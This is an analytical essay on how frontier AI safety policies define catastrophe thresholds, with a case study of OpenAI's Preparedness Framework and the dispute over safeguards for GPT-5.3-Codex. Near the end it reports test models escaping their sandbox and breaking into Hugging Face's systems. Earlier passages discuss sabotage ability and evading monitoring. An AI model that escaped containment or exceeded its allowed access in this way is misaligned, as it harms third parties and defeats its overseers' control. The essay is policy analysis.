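# Defining catastrophe thresholds in frontier AI safety policies

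## What a catastrophe threshold does, and how a definition can be judged

A catastrophe threshold is a level of harm, or of ability to cause harm, that an AI developer or a government decides in advance will trigger special duties. Developers set these thresholds in frontier AI safety policies, which are public documents that describe how a company will test its most capable models for severe dangers and what it will do if it finds them. California, New York and the European Union have since written their own thresholds into law. The wording varies ("severe harm", "catastrophic risk", "systemic risk"), and so does what a developer must do once a model or an event meets the definition.

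METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed frontier AI safety policies in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined them later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve policies that existed by December 2025, from developers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

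### From a harm to a duty

In most of these policies, the developer names a harm bad enough to plan for, describes a capability that would make the harm possible, tests its models for that capability, and commits to act if a model has it. The developer connects the capability to the harm with a threat model, which is a plausible account of how the capability could lead to the harm. Google DeepMind, for instance, traces the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then sets its "Critical Capability Levels" at the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow one of those paths. The threat models METR found most often were help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

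OpenAI's 2025 policy on biological and chemical weapons has all four links. The harm is what the company calls severe harm. The capability is a level named "High", which a model reaches when it can give a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. To test for a capability like this, developers can, for example, compare a model's answers to long biology questions with those of experts, or run trials to see how much further novices get with the model than without it. The duty is not to deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the next level, "Critical", the company requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

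If a developer's definition of severe harm leaves out some kind of damage, its staff have no reason to write a threat model for it or build a test. In the policy versions that METR compared, Google DeepMind tracked harmful manipulation, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon did not. Policies can also omit later steps. All twelve companies described measures to limit the misuse of a deployed model, but only nine stated capability thresholds, eight stated conditions for halting development, and seven committed to drawing out a model's full abilities in tests. Cohere and NVIDIA had safeguards without capability thresholds, so it is unclear when their policies would require stronger safeguards.

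### Harm, capability and scope

These texts contain three kinds of threshold, and arguments go wrong when people confuse them. A harm threshold is the amount or kind of damage that counts as severe or catastrophic. OpenAI sets this at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. A capability threshold describes what a model can do. One in the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A scope threshold determines which models or developers a rule covers. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, puts its main duties on a "large frontier developer", defined by the computing power used in training and by company revenue.

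Each kind calls for different evidence. Anyone with access to a company's accounts can check its revenue, but revenue doesn't measure danger, since a small firm may have a more hazardous model than a large one. Before release, testers can check whether a model has a capability, but they can only forecast whether it will cause harm on the scale of a harm threshold. A model can therefore cross a capability threshold before anyone has been harmed, and a model that has crossed none could still contribute to a large number of deaths.

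The lines may also be drawn by different parties. California's legislature defined the harm and the scope, but each large developer must publish how it defines and assesses the capability thresholds. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, similarly lets signatories define their own risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable, be based on model capabilities, and include at least one that the model has not yet reached.

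### Explication: making a vague concept exact

Philosophers who practice conceptual engineering, the assessment and improvement of concepts, judge a definition by whether it does its job, rather than by whether it matches ordinary use, as a dictionary-maker would. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a work led from Google DeepMind, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) distinguish what an AI assistant is from what one should be, given our practical aims. They chose to engineer their definition, partly because the term was so new and so loosely used that studying its usage would not uncover one stable concept. "Catastrophic risk" from AI is a similarly new and loosely used term.

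The oldest tool of this kind is explication, which comes from Rudolf Carnap (1891–1970), a German-born logician and philosopher. In 1950 he described it as "transforming a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The old concept is the explicandum and the new one the explicatum. One first uses examples and informal explanation to pick out which use of the word is at issue, then lays down rules for the new concept.

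The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* explains that Carnap judged a new concept by four qualities, each a matter of degree. The concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in the uses that matter, and it should be more exact. It should also be fruitful, meaning that scientists or philosophers can use it to state laws and build theories. The fourth quality, simplicity, decides between candidates that tie on the other three.

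A definition can be similar to the everyday concept it replaces and still reclassify some cases. The everyday concept of a fish once included whales, and biologists replaced it with a narrower one that excluded them because it served biology better. Some cases, though, are not open to revision. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, uses the example of hardness in minerals. Mineralogists count one mineral as harder than another if it scratches the other and leaves a visible mark. They can accept small anomalies, such as minerals that resist scratching better on one face than on another, but a definition that made diamonds soft would have failed. Likewise, a definition of catastrophe must include an engineered pandemic that kills a million people. The difficulty is in deciding whether to include events that are much smaller or stranger.

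Carnap's work on probability shows a problem that can also affect definitions of risk, which is that one word can cover two concepts. Scientists often say that evidence "confirms" a hypothesis, and Carnap distinguished two senses of the word. In the absolute sense, evidence E confirms hypothesis H if the probability of H given E, written P(H | E), exceeds some fixed level. In the incremental sense, E confirms H if it raises the probability of H, so that P(H | E) > P(H). If the fixed level is 90 percent, evidence that raises the probability of a hypothesis from 1 percent to 5 percent confirms it incrementally but leaves it far below the level for absolute confirmation. The philosopher Carl Hempel had shown that several plausible assumptions about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap attributed this absurd result to mixing the two concepts, since some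 of the assumptions concerned absolute confirmation and others incremental confirmation.

The same distinction applies to "risk". A policy can test whether the danger with the model in the world is above some level, or whether the model has raised the danger above a baseline. A model can easily pass one test and fail the other.

Brun points out that a theory built on fairly vague concepts may do better overall than its more exact rivals. On Carnap's approach, no replacement for a vague concept is the only correct one, but some serve a given purpose better than others. Safety policies don't state scientific laws, so for them fruitfulness has to mean something more practical, such as whether the threshold separates models and events that call for different treatment. A death toll is exact and simple, but how well it meets Carnap's other two criteria, similarity to the original concept and fruitfulness,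 depends on the purpose of the definition.

### Ameliorative analysis: what the concept is for

*Gender and Race* (Haslanger 2000) starts from that question. Sally Haslanger, a philosopher at MIT, distinguishes three ways to approach a question like "What is knowledge?" A conceptual inquiry spells out the concept people already have. A descriptive inquiry examines the things they apply the word to, to find out what natural or social kind, if any, the word tracks. Her own approach, which she called "analytical" and later "ameliorative", is to work out what purpose the concept is needed for and which concept would serve that purpose best. On this approach, facts about the world are not enough to settle what gender or race is, because people also have to decide what they need the terms to pick out.

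Haslanger's example shows how much a definition produced by this method can differ from ordinary usage. She starts with her purpose, which is to find concepts that are effective tools against injustice, especially ones that help identify and explain lasting inequalities between males and females. She then defines gender by social position, so that being a woman means occupying a subordinate place in a social hierarchy in which sexual difference marks people's positions. Under this definition, someone could be a woman without feeling like one, or even without having a female body. Haslanger does not claim that people have always meant this by the word, and she allows that other concerns may call for other definitions.

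Different purposes call for different catastrophe thresholds. Halting the development of a model is costly, which is a reason to reserve a rule that does so for very large harms. A reporting rule needs a lower threshold, because a state that wants to learn from accidents needs to hear about small ones too. Some writers argue for a concept of AI safety much wider than catastrophe. Haslanger also asks which concept serves our *legitimate* purposes. The word "legitimate" matters here because a threshold can serve to keep a product on sale, though no company would offer that as the justification.

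*Measuring the right thing* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2025) applies the method to tests. Its procedure is to decide what a concept is for, then choose a specific interpretation of it, and only then choose a number to measure. Its main example is fairness in lending. A bank's algorithm could approve loans at equal rates across social groups, or it could make false positive errors at equal rates, but the various statistical measures of fairness can almost never all be optimized at once. The paper cites simulations in which equal approval rates led lenders to give disadvantaged groups many loans that they could not afford. The resulting defaults could leave those groups worse off than if they had never borrowed, in which case maximizing the metric would be a mistake even though it can be measured exactly. The same mistake is possible when choosing a test for a capability threshold. A model's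 score on written biology questions is precise, but it may be a poor guide to whether a novice could make a weapon with the model's help.

### Metalinguistic negotiation: arguing about a word by using it

Disagreements about whether something counts as a catastrophe are often substantive, even when they are about how to use the word. Plunkett and Sundell (2013) call this kind of dispute a metalinguistic negotiation. The speakers use a word in conflicting ways, and by doing so each presses a view about how people should use it. In one example, two cooks taste the same chili. Oscar calls it spicy and Callie says that it is not spicy at all. They agree about the taste, and no settled fact fixes how hot a dish must be to count as spicy. They are negotiating where to set the threshold, which matters because in a kitchen, whether anybody adds more spice depends on the label.

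People can have the same kind of dispute over words that have no adjustable scale. The philosopher Peter Ludlow heard a sports radio debate about whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the greatest athletes of the twentieth century. Both speakers knew how fast the horse was and what it had won. One applied "athlete" to animals and the other never did, so each spoke truly in their own sense of the word. They still disagreed about which sense the list should use and, more fundamentally, about who deserves that sort of honor.

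Their example of torture is the most similar to catastrophe thresholds. One speaker in a policy debate says that waterboarding is torture, following the United Nations, which defines torture as inflicting severe physical or mental suffering to obtain information or to punish. Another denies it, following the US Justice Department's former practice of reserving the word for pain as extreme as that of death, organ failure, or permanent loss of an important bodily function. Recognizing that the two speakers mean different things does not settle the argument, because laws and moral judgments depend on the word, and one definition may serve those purposes better than the other. A high enough severity threshold exempts conduct from a prohibition without anyone having to defend the conduct itself.

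Plunkett and Sundell's later paper, *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation* (2023), describes how much these disputes vary. Two restaurant partners writing a menu want to agree on "spicy", while the debaters on the radio may have no hope of persuading each other and may be speaking mainly to the listeners. Some speakers use the indirect form to advance a moral view while avoiding accountability for stating it. People may not realize that they are negotiating over a word, and may deny it when told. Plunkett and Sundell usually argue that their analysis of a particular dispute is plausible, and seldom that the dispute definitely fits it.

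That modesty is worth keeping when a developer and its critics disagree over whether a model has reached a threshold. They may disagree about the test results, which is a question of fact, about what the policy means as written, which is a question of interpretation, or about what it ought to mean, and only in the last case are they negotiating. People can use one sentence, such as "this model poses a catastrophic risk", to make all three kinds of claim in a single conversation.

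### Open texture: the clear core and the doubtful edge

People who agree on a definition will still meet cases that it does not settle. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this in 1958 with a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park, in a passage reproduced on Harvard's *legal theory* page. The rule plainly keeps out cars, but it is unclear whether it also keeps out bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or airplanes. Hart argued that general words must have a "core of settled meaning" for people to communicate with them, and that a "penumbra of debatable cases" surrounds this core. Bix (1991) explains that deciding a case in the penumbra often means settling what a general term covers for the purpose of the rule.

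Lawmakers cannot avoid the problem by giving up general words. Hart observes in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* that a large society cannot give each person separate directions, so its laws have to refer mainly to classes of people, acts and things, and depend on people to recognize the instances. Drafters form those classes with certain cases in mind, and they have made no decision about later events that combine features in ways they never considered.

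Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart* traces the term for this feature, "open texture", back before Hart to a 1945 paper by the Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who first spoke in German of the "porosity" of concepts. Open texture differs from ordinary vagueness because a term can be exact for every case met so far and still fail to settle the next one. This limits how far a number can clarify a catastrophe threshold. A stated number of deaths settles how many are required, but not whether a model caused a death when a person chose to act on its advice, or whether a year of linked cyberattacks counts as one event or many.

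Lon Fuller, who debated Hart in the *Harvard Law Review*, thought the problem extended beyond borderline cases. His counterexample was a working military truck that townspeople want to put in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule forbids it. As Schauer recounts in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Fuller concluded that the language of a rule could never determine a legal outcome by itself. That seems too strong, since the rule's language appears enough to keep an ordinary car out of the park. But on either man's view, someone has to decide the doubtful cases, and under a company policy that is usually the company.

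### The objection that a new definition changes the subject

In 1963, the Oxford philosopher Peter Strawson challenged Carnap on revising concepts. He wrote that someone who takes a problem framed in ordinary terms and substitutes exact ones has chosen "to change the subject" instead of solving the problem.

Carnap replied that many philosophical problems arise from the imprecision of ordinary language, and that a problem that disappears once people state it exactly was never real. He added that everyday language has no special authority, since people could have grown up with a very different one, and that no sharp border divides it from precise, constructed languages. His point about unreal problems helps little here, because whether a company may release a model that could help somebody kill thousands of people remains a real question however precisely people state it.

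Haslanger's reply is more useful. Ordinary concepts are vague and differ from speaker to speaker, so they can be stretched or shrunk, but she sets two conditions for keeping the old word for the new concept. The semantic condition is that the term keeps its central functions, such as helping to organize or explain the core phenomena people used it to identify. The political condition concerns the change's goals and its effects, including unintended ones. Brun gives Carnap's similarity requirement much the same role, which is to keep the old concept's useful functions available and guard against a mere change of topic.

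These conditions make it possible to check Strawson's complaint. Suppose a developer promises to stop work if its model could cause a catastrophe, and later narrows "catastrophe" to exclude some events it once covered. The complaint has little force if the new wording catches the same dangers with fewer false alarms. But the developer has changed the subject if the word still reassures the public even though the developer now promises less.

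### Why a stipulated definition does not end the argument

When a legislature defines "catastrophic risk" in a statute, it stipulates a meaning. In Brun's terms, a reportive definition records how people use a word and may be true or false, while a stipulative definition expresses a decision and can only be more or less useful. Evidence that people use the term differently therefore can't refute California's definition.

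Legislators, however, rarely coin a new word. They redefine one that already matters to people, and speakers then shift between the old meaning and the new one. Brun gives the example of a rule that a person becomes an adult at 18. The rule makes every 18-year-old an adult if it is a stipulation, but it may be wrong about some of them if it is a report of what people ordinarily mean by "adult". Someone who calls an event a catastrophe regardless of the statutory definition has not misread the statute. They are more likely arguing for an amendment, or for a different definition in the next state to pass a law. The stipulated definition is also made up of general words that have open texture, as do the words in any further definition of them.

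Company policies are also stipulations, but companies write the policies that bind them. All twelve policies that METR compared included provisions for revision. Revision is often sensible because knowledge of the risks improves, but it also allows a developer that loses an argument about whether its model meets a definition to then change the definition.

### Five questions for any definition

1. What is it for? A threshold may serve to stop a release, to set off a report to the state, or to sort companies into those that a law covers and those that it does not. A wording that suits one of these jobs can be useless for another.

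2. What does it leave out? The way to find out is to try cases on it, both real events and invented ones, much as mineralogists would try a diamond on a new scale of hardness. Whole kinds of harm may be missing, and so may events that fall just short of a figure.

3. Who decides whether it applies? The judge may be the developer, a regulator, a court or an outside tester. Open texture guarantees that this person or body will have real choices to make.

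4. What follows if it does? The answer ranges from a duty to halt development down to a paragraph in a published document. Where little follows, a strict definition costs its author little.

5. Can the party bound by it rewrite it? If so, it matters whether that party must give notice and reasons, and whether a new wording can release a model that the old one would have held back.

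## OpenAI's "severe harm" and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI published its first frontier safety policy in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. Both versions define their harm threshold in a footnote. The *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defined "catastrophic risk" as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or kill or severely harm "many individuals". This included existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the term "severe harm" instead and replaces "many individuals" with a number. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

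An attack that killed 300 people would arguably have met the 2023 definition, since 300 people are many, but it falls short of the 2025 one. Most people would call such an attack a catastrophe, so in Carnap's terms the new definition is more exact but somewhat less similar to ordinary usage. It still isn't fully exact. "Thousands" might start at 1,000 or 2,000, and the footnote doesn't specify whether the deaths must come from a single event or how large a part the model must play in them.

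OpenAI says it set a high bar for "severe harm" so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work deals with many smaller harms. This argument is ameliorative, since it starts from the concept's purpose. It is good if that other work is reliable, because the framework's reports and halting rules are built around harms above the bar.

### Which capabilities OpenAI tracks

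OpenAI uses the harm threshold early, to decide which capabilities to test for, and no duty in the framework depends on thousands of people having died. A capability becomes a "Tracked Category" only if the resulting risk meets five criteria. The risk must be plausible, meaning that someone can trace a causal path from the capability to severe harm. It must be measurable with tests that closely follow the potential for that harm. It must be severe, as defined in the footnote. It must be "net new", so that people could not already cause the same outcome, at the same scale or cost, with existing tools such as those of 2021. And it must be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel the harm at once or that no feasible measure can prevent it once the process has begun.

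Because OpenAI requires that a capability be measurable, one that could threaten a great many lives could stay off the list if nobody had worked out how to measure it. OpenAI puts such capabilities on a second list, "Research Categories", and promises to develop threat models and tests for them. One entry is long-range autonomy, which OpenAI defines as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions sufficient to realize a High-level threat such as a cyberattack. In 2023 the company had tracked "model autonomy" as a full category. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the demotion, arguing that autonomy was emerging too quickly for the risk to be called immature.

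The 2025 version tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to the research list and removed persuasion from the framework. The 2023 text had set the top level of persuasion at a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest, which OpenAI then called "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". In the 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", without naming the criterion they failed, and that many of them need society-level solutions. OpenAI said in its announcement of the change, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), that it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

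Persuasion had never clearly counted as a catastrophic risk, even under the 2023 definition, because a manipulated election need not kill anyone or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Dropping it made the list more consistent with the footnote. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the removal seemed right, though he remained somewhat worried about models that manipulate and deceive. Whether a definition of severe harm should cover damage to political institutions is a separate question, and neither of OpenAI's footnotes mentions such damage.

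### What High and Critical require

A capability is High if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm. It is Critical if it presents a meaningful risk of a new kind of route, one with no ready precedent. The duties at High differ by category:

| Tracked category | What a High model can do | What OpenAI then requires |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Give novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external release |
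| Cybersecurity | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Security controls; safeguards against misuse for external release; safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use |
| AI self-improvement | Help as much as a strong mid-career research engineer assigned to every OpenAI researcher, compared with 2024 | Security controls |

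Misalignment here means the model itself acts against its developer's intentions, as opposed to a person misusing it. At the Critical level, in all three categories, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would be adequate.

Fortune (2025) described the new version as looser, since OpenAI had previously said that it would release nothing above "medium" risk and would now consider releasing High models. The change is smaller than this suggests, because under the 2023 rule OpenAI rated a model again after adding safeguards, so a dangerous model could come down to medium and be released. The company now rates the model's capability and judges the safeguards separately. It calls its earlier method flawed, and Stein-Perlman agreed in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, because a model with safeguards may refuse a plain test question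 and still help a user who knows how to get around the refusal. However, the old rule set a maximum risk level for the safeguarded model, while the new one requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm and lets OpenAI decide what is sufficient.

A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders reviews the tests and safeguards and makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the group. The board can reverse that decision.

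Version 2 still appears to be in force. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, said that the company "will evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting was under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated a new model under the framework and linked to the April 2025 announcement. OpenAI does not seem to have published a replacement since. It is unclear who now applies the framework day to day. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded that team in July, but OpenAI says that the team remains.

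### A lower figure for regulators

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with a much lower harm threshold. It explains how the company meets its legal obligations, including those under California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice. It covers foreseeable and material risks of "severe harm", including the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident.

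OpenAI therefore uses "severe harm" for two very different thresholds. Taking "thousands" as at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" as at least $200 billion, the Preparedness Framework's threshold is about 40 times higher for deaths and 200 times higher for money. A cyberattack that killed nobody and destroyed $50 billion of property would be far above the governance document's threshold but well below the Preparedness Framework's. OpenAI acknowledges the mismatch, writing that the Preparedness Framework "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk" because it reflects the company's own evolving practices. That is defensible if the two texts serve different purposes, since a legal document has to follow the legislature's figure and a company may reasonably keep its most expensive precautions for larger disasters. In the OpenAI (2026) announcement, however, the company called the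 Preparedness Framework "the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The governance document also shares much of the framework's wording, and its definition of the middle tier for hacking ability matches the framework's definition of High almost word for word. A reader of both texts could easily assume that "severe harm" means the same in each.

The governance document also departs from the California statute it is meant to satisfy. The statute counts serious injuries as well as deaths toward its figure of 50, while OpenAI's sentence mentions only deaths. A chemical release that killed 10 people and seriously injured 400 would therefore meet the statute's figure but not OpenAI's. The omission probably has no legal effect, because OpenAI introduces its figure with "including" and states elsewhere in the document that it means catastrophic risks as California defines them. It could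 still matter in practice if employees use the shorter sentence to decide which scenarios to plan for.

The two documents also differ on manipulation. OpenAI left persuasion out of the Preparedness Framework but lists "harmful manipulation" as a risk in the Frontier Governance Framework, with influence operations and election interference as examples. The listing has had little effect so far. The company calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

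### GPT-5.3-Codex reaches High, or might have

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and carries out long tasks on a computer. In the safety report for the release, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time. It did so as a precaution, because it had no definitive evidence of High capability but could not rule it out. The model had met OpenAI's thresholds on three tests: professional-level hacking puzzles, a benchmark of real flaws in web applications, and a set of simulated network attacks, where it completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI considers passing all three necessary for High but not sufficient, since the simulated networks had no active defenders and real attacks are messier. An outside firm, Irregular, found that the model solved none of the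 challenges in another test of multi-stage attacks.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less guarded, calling GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). The difference in tone did not affect the company's duties. OpenAI accepted that treating the model as High triggered the associated safeguards, but there was a dispute over which safeguards those were.

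Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to put safeguards against misalignment in place, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The group said this broke California's Senate Bill 53, which since January had required large developers to follow their own published frameworks. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied.

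The disputed clause is a bullet point in the Preparedness Framework's table, under High cybersecurity. It calls for "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" (described in an appendix) "for large-scale internal deployment". In the neighboring column, OpenAI describes the risk these safeguards address. In a passage beginning "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", it warns that such a model, if it could also get past the company's sandboxes and monitoring, might leave OpenAI unable to track or reduce any other risk.

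OpenAI had anticipated the charge in a note in the system card. It wrote that it had "recently realized" that its wording was ambiguous and could suggest that every internal deployment of a model with High cybersecurity capability required these safeguards. It said it meant to require them only when High capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked.

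### The case for each reading

On the Midas Project's reading, a High rating in cybersecurity is enough to trigger the duty. The bullet point limits the duty to large-scale internal deployments but contains no condition about autonomy, which OpenAI could evidently have added if it had wanted one. Nolan reported that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote on X that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

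Two other passages in the Preparedness Framework support this reading. The appendix that the clause cites lists claims OpenAI can use to show that a model is safe from misalignment, and the first is that the model is not capable of acting autonomously. That claim would have little use if the duty applied only to models already known to be autonomous, but it makes sense if the duty applies to every High cybersecurity model and OpenAI can meet it by showing that a particular model is not autonomous. The list of Research Categories also has a separate entry for autonomous models, where OpenAI's "potential response" to long-range autonomy is to require a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that is High in any tracked category. The cybersecurity clause would add little to that entry if it also depended on autonomy.

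OpenAI interprets the clause in light of the table's purpose. The clause appears in a column headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so on OpenAI's reading each safeguard should address a risk in the column beside it. For High cybersecurity, the only risk listed there that involves a model escaping its developer's control requires long-range autonomy. A model that can find software flaws but cannot pursue a plan for long without direction doesn't present that risk, so it doesn't need safeguards against it. Lon Fuller made the same kind of argument about the military truck in the park when he interpreted the rule in light of its purpose.

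There is also independent evidence that the text was unclear. Ten months before the dispute, when no model had reached High in cybersecurity and the question had no practical effect, Stein-Perlman tried to work out when the duty applied. He wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that High cybersecurity capability would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards, but added in a footnote that they might apply only if the model also had long-range autonomy. He is a severe critic of OpenAI, so he had no reason to invent an ambiguity in its favor.

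The first reading seems better, mainly because of the appendix, but someone could have held the second in good faith from the start. OpenAI's timing is harder to defend. It wrote the framework and had most of a year to notice the problem, but it explained what the clause meant only in the report on the first model the clause applied to. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

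### Who had to show what about autonomy

A lack of autonomy would help OpenAI under either reading, so the two are closer in practice than they appear. They differ over the burden of proof. If the duty applied, OpenAI had to make its case in a Safeguards Report, which sets out how harm could occur and how well each safeguard works, and the Safety Advisory Group had to find that case sufficient. Otherwise, OpenAI needed only to conclude that the model was not autonomous enough to trigger the duty.

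The evidence for that conclusion was thin. OpenAI wrote that it had no robust tests or threshold for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies, such as a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. Some findings in the system card suggest more autonomy. OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" in the simulated attacks, and a US government testing center observed the model making progress on difficult hacking tasks for tens of hours. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found it better at sabotaging AI research tasks than earlier models and warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model cannot do. These findings don't show long-range autonomy in OpenAI's sense, which requires carrying out a whole attack without human direction.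 Apollo's tasks were short, and the model failed the hardest scenarios for evading defenses.

OpenAI applied different standards to cybersecurity and autonomy. It could not rule out that the model had High cybersecurity capability, so it treated the model as High. Its tests for autonomy were weaker, yet it treated the lack of good evidence as a reason to proceed. If it had asked whether it could rule out long-range autonomy, it might have had to apply the safeguards under its own reading of the clause.

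OpenAI had already been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, and said the results suggested a low tendency toward misalignment. But the monitoring system reviewed the model's actions only after they had happened, and OpenAI acknowledged that the system could not prevent harm in the way that would be "adequate for a Safeguards Report".

### A dispute about a text

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was mostly about what OpenAI's policy said, though it also involved a factual question about the model's autonomy. The two sides disagreed about whether a condition in one column of a table carried over to the next. This was mostly not a metalinguistic negotiation, a dispute over how words should be used, because both sides used "High", "misalignment" and "long-range autonomy" in the senses OpenAI had given them. Drafts or meeting notes from 2025 could show what the writers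 intended, which would be strong evidence for one side. Evidence of that kind would not settle a metalinguistic dispute such as whether waterboarding should count as torture.

One part of the exchange resembles a negotiation. OpenAI called the clause "ambiguous", and Calvin denied that it was. No sharp line separates an ambiguous rule from a clear one that somebody has misread. The label mattered because OpenAI had broken the clause if it was clear, but had clarified it if it was ambiguous. The two may have been contesting how freely a company should be allowed to call its own promises ambiguous, or each may just have been reporting how they read the sentence.

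OpenAI has promised to make its intended meaning "more explicit" in future versions. Parties to a dispute over what a text means usually can't rewrite the text, but OpenAI wrote the clause that binds it. The change would decide future cases in OpenAI's favor without showing that its reading was right in February.

### No public ruling

No official body appears to have publicly decided the matter. California's Attorney General enforces Senate Bill 53, and penalties could run into millions of dollars. In February, the office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In July, after OpenAI models had escaped a test environment, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again asking whether the company had properly implemented the same safeguards. OpenAI has not published a new version of the framework with the clarification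 it promised, so the clause remains unchanged.

A similar complaint might be harder to bring under state law. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework states that it is the framework Senate Bill 53 requires the company to publish. Its section on safety mitigations commits OpenAI to measures suited to a model's capability and deployment, but has no equivalent of the disputed clause. The specific promise about misalignment safeguards remains in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI says goes beyond current legal requirements in some places.

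## OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking ability and the events of July to September 2026

The February dispute was about High, the lower of OpenAI's two capability thresholds for hacking. In July 2026, people began to argue about the higher threshold, Critical, which places a heavier duty on OpenAI. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions.

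A model meets the first condition if, when equipped with tools, it can find zero-days (flaws the software's maker does not yet know about) and build working exploits, which use those flaws to break in. It must be able to build exploits "of all severity levels" that work in "many hardened real-world critical systems", and do so "without human intervention". A model meets the second condition if it can plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal.

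### What the qualifiers require

The hardest phrase to interpret is "all severity levels". Security specialists grade flaws by how much damage an attacker could do with them. The phrase might mean that exploits are required at every grade, up to the worst, or that an exploit of any grade counts. The first reading fits the framework better, because OpenAI reserves Critical for threats with "no ready precedent", and people routinely find minor flaws.

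OpenAI does not specify a number for "many". A "hardened" system is one whose owners have strengthened its defenses, which is a matter of degree. A model at the lower threshold, High, can automate attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, while a Critical model can attack "hardened" ones, so part of the difference between the levels depends on the word "reasonably". "Without human intervention" excludes a model that needs an expert to suggest ideas or steer it away from dead ends. It is less clear whether a model would still qualify if a person told it to try again.

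Only the second condition uses the word "novel". This requirement may be less demanding than it sounds, because the framework's examples of novel operations include those that use a new zero-day. An otherwise ordinary break-in might therefore qualify if it relied on a previously unknown flaw. The second condition also leaves out "many", "critical systems" and "all severity levels", which makes it easier to meet in those respects.

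Once a model is Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". Under this clause, the halt can end once OpenAI has specified an adequate standard, although other passages also require working safeguards during development. The framework's table refers readers to an appendix that describes the standard for High models, but it gives no reference for Critical models. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but it was still using the same version when one did.

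### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working exploit. It reduced the models' safeguards to see their full capabilities, and ran them in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. The models got around both barriers. Between July 11 and July 13, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, using login credentials left exposed online and previously unknown flaws.

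OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a new public model that OpenAI rated High, played a smaller part.

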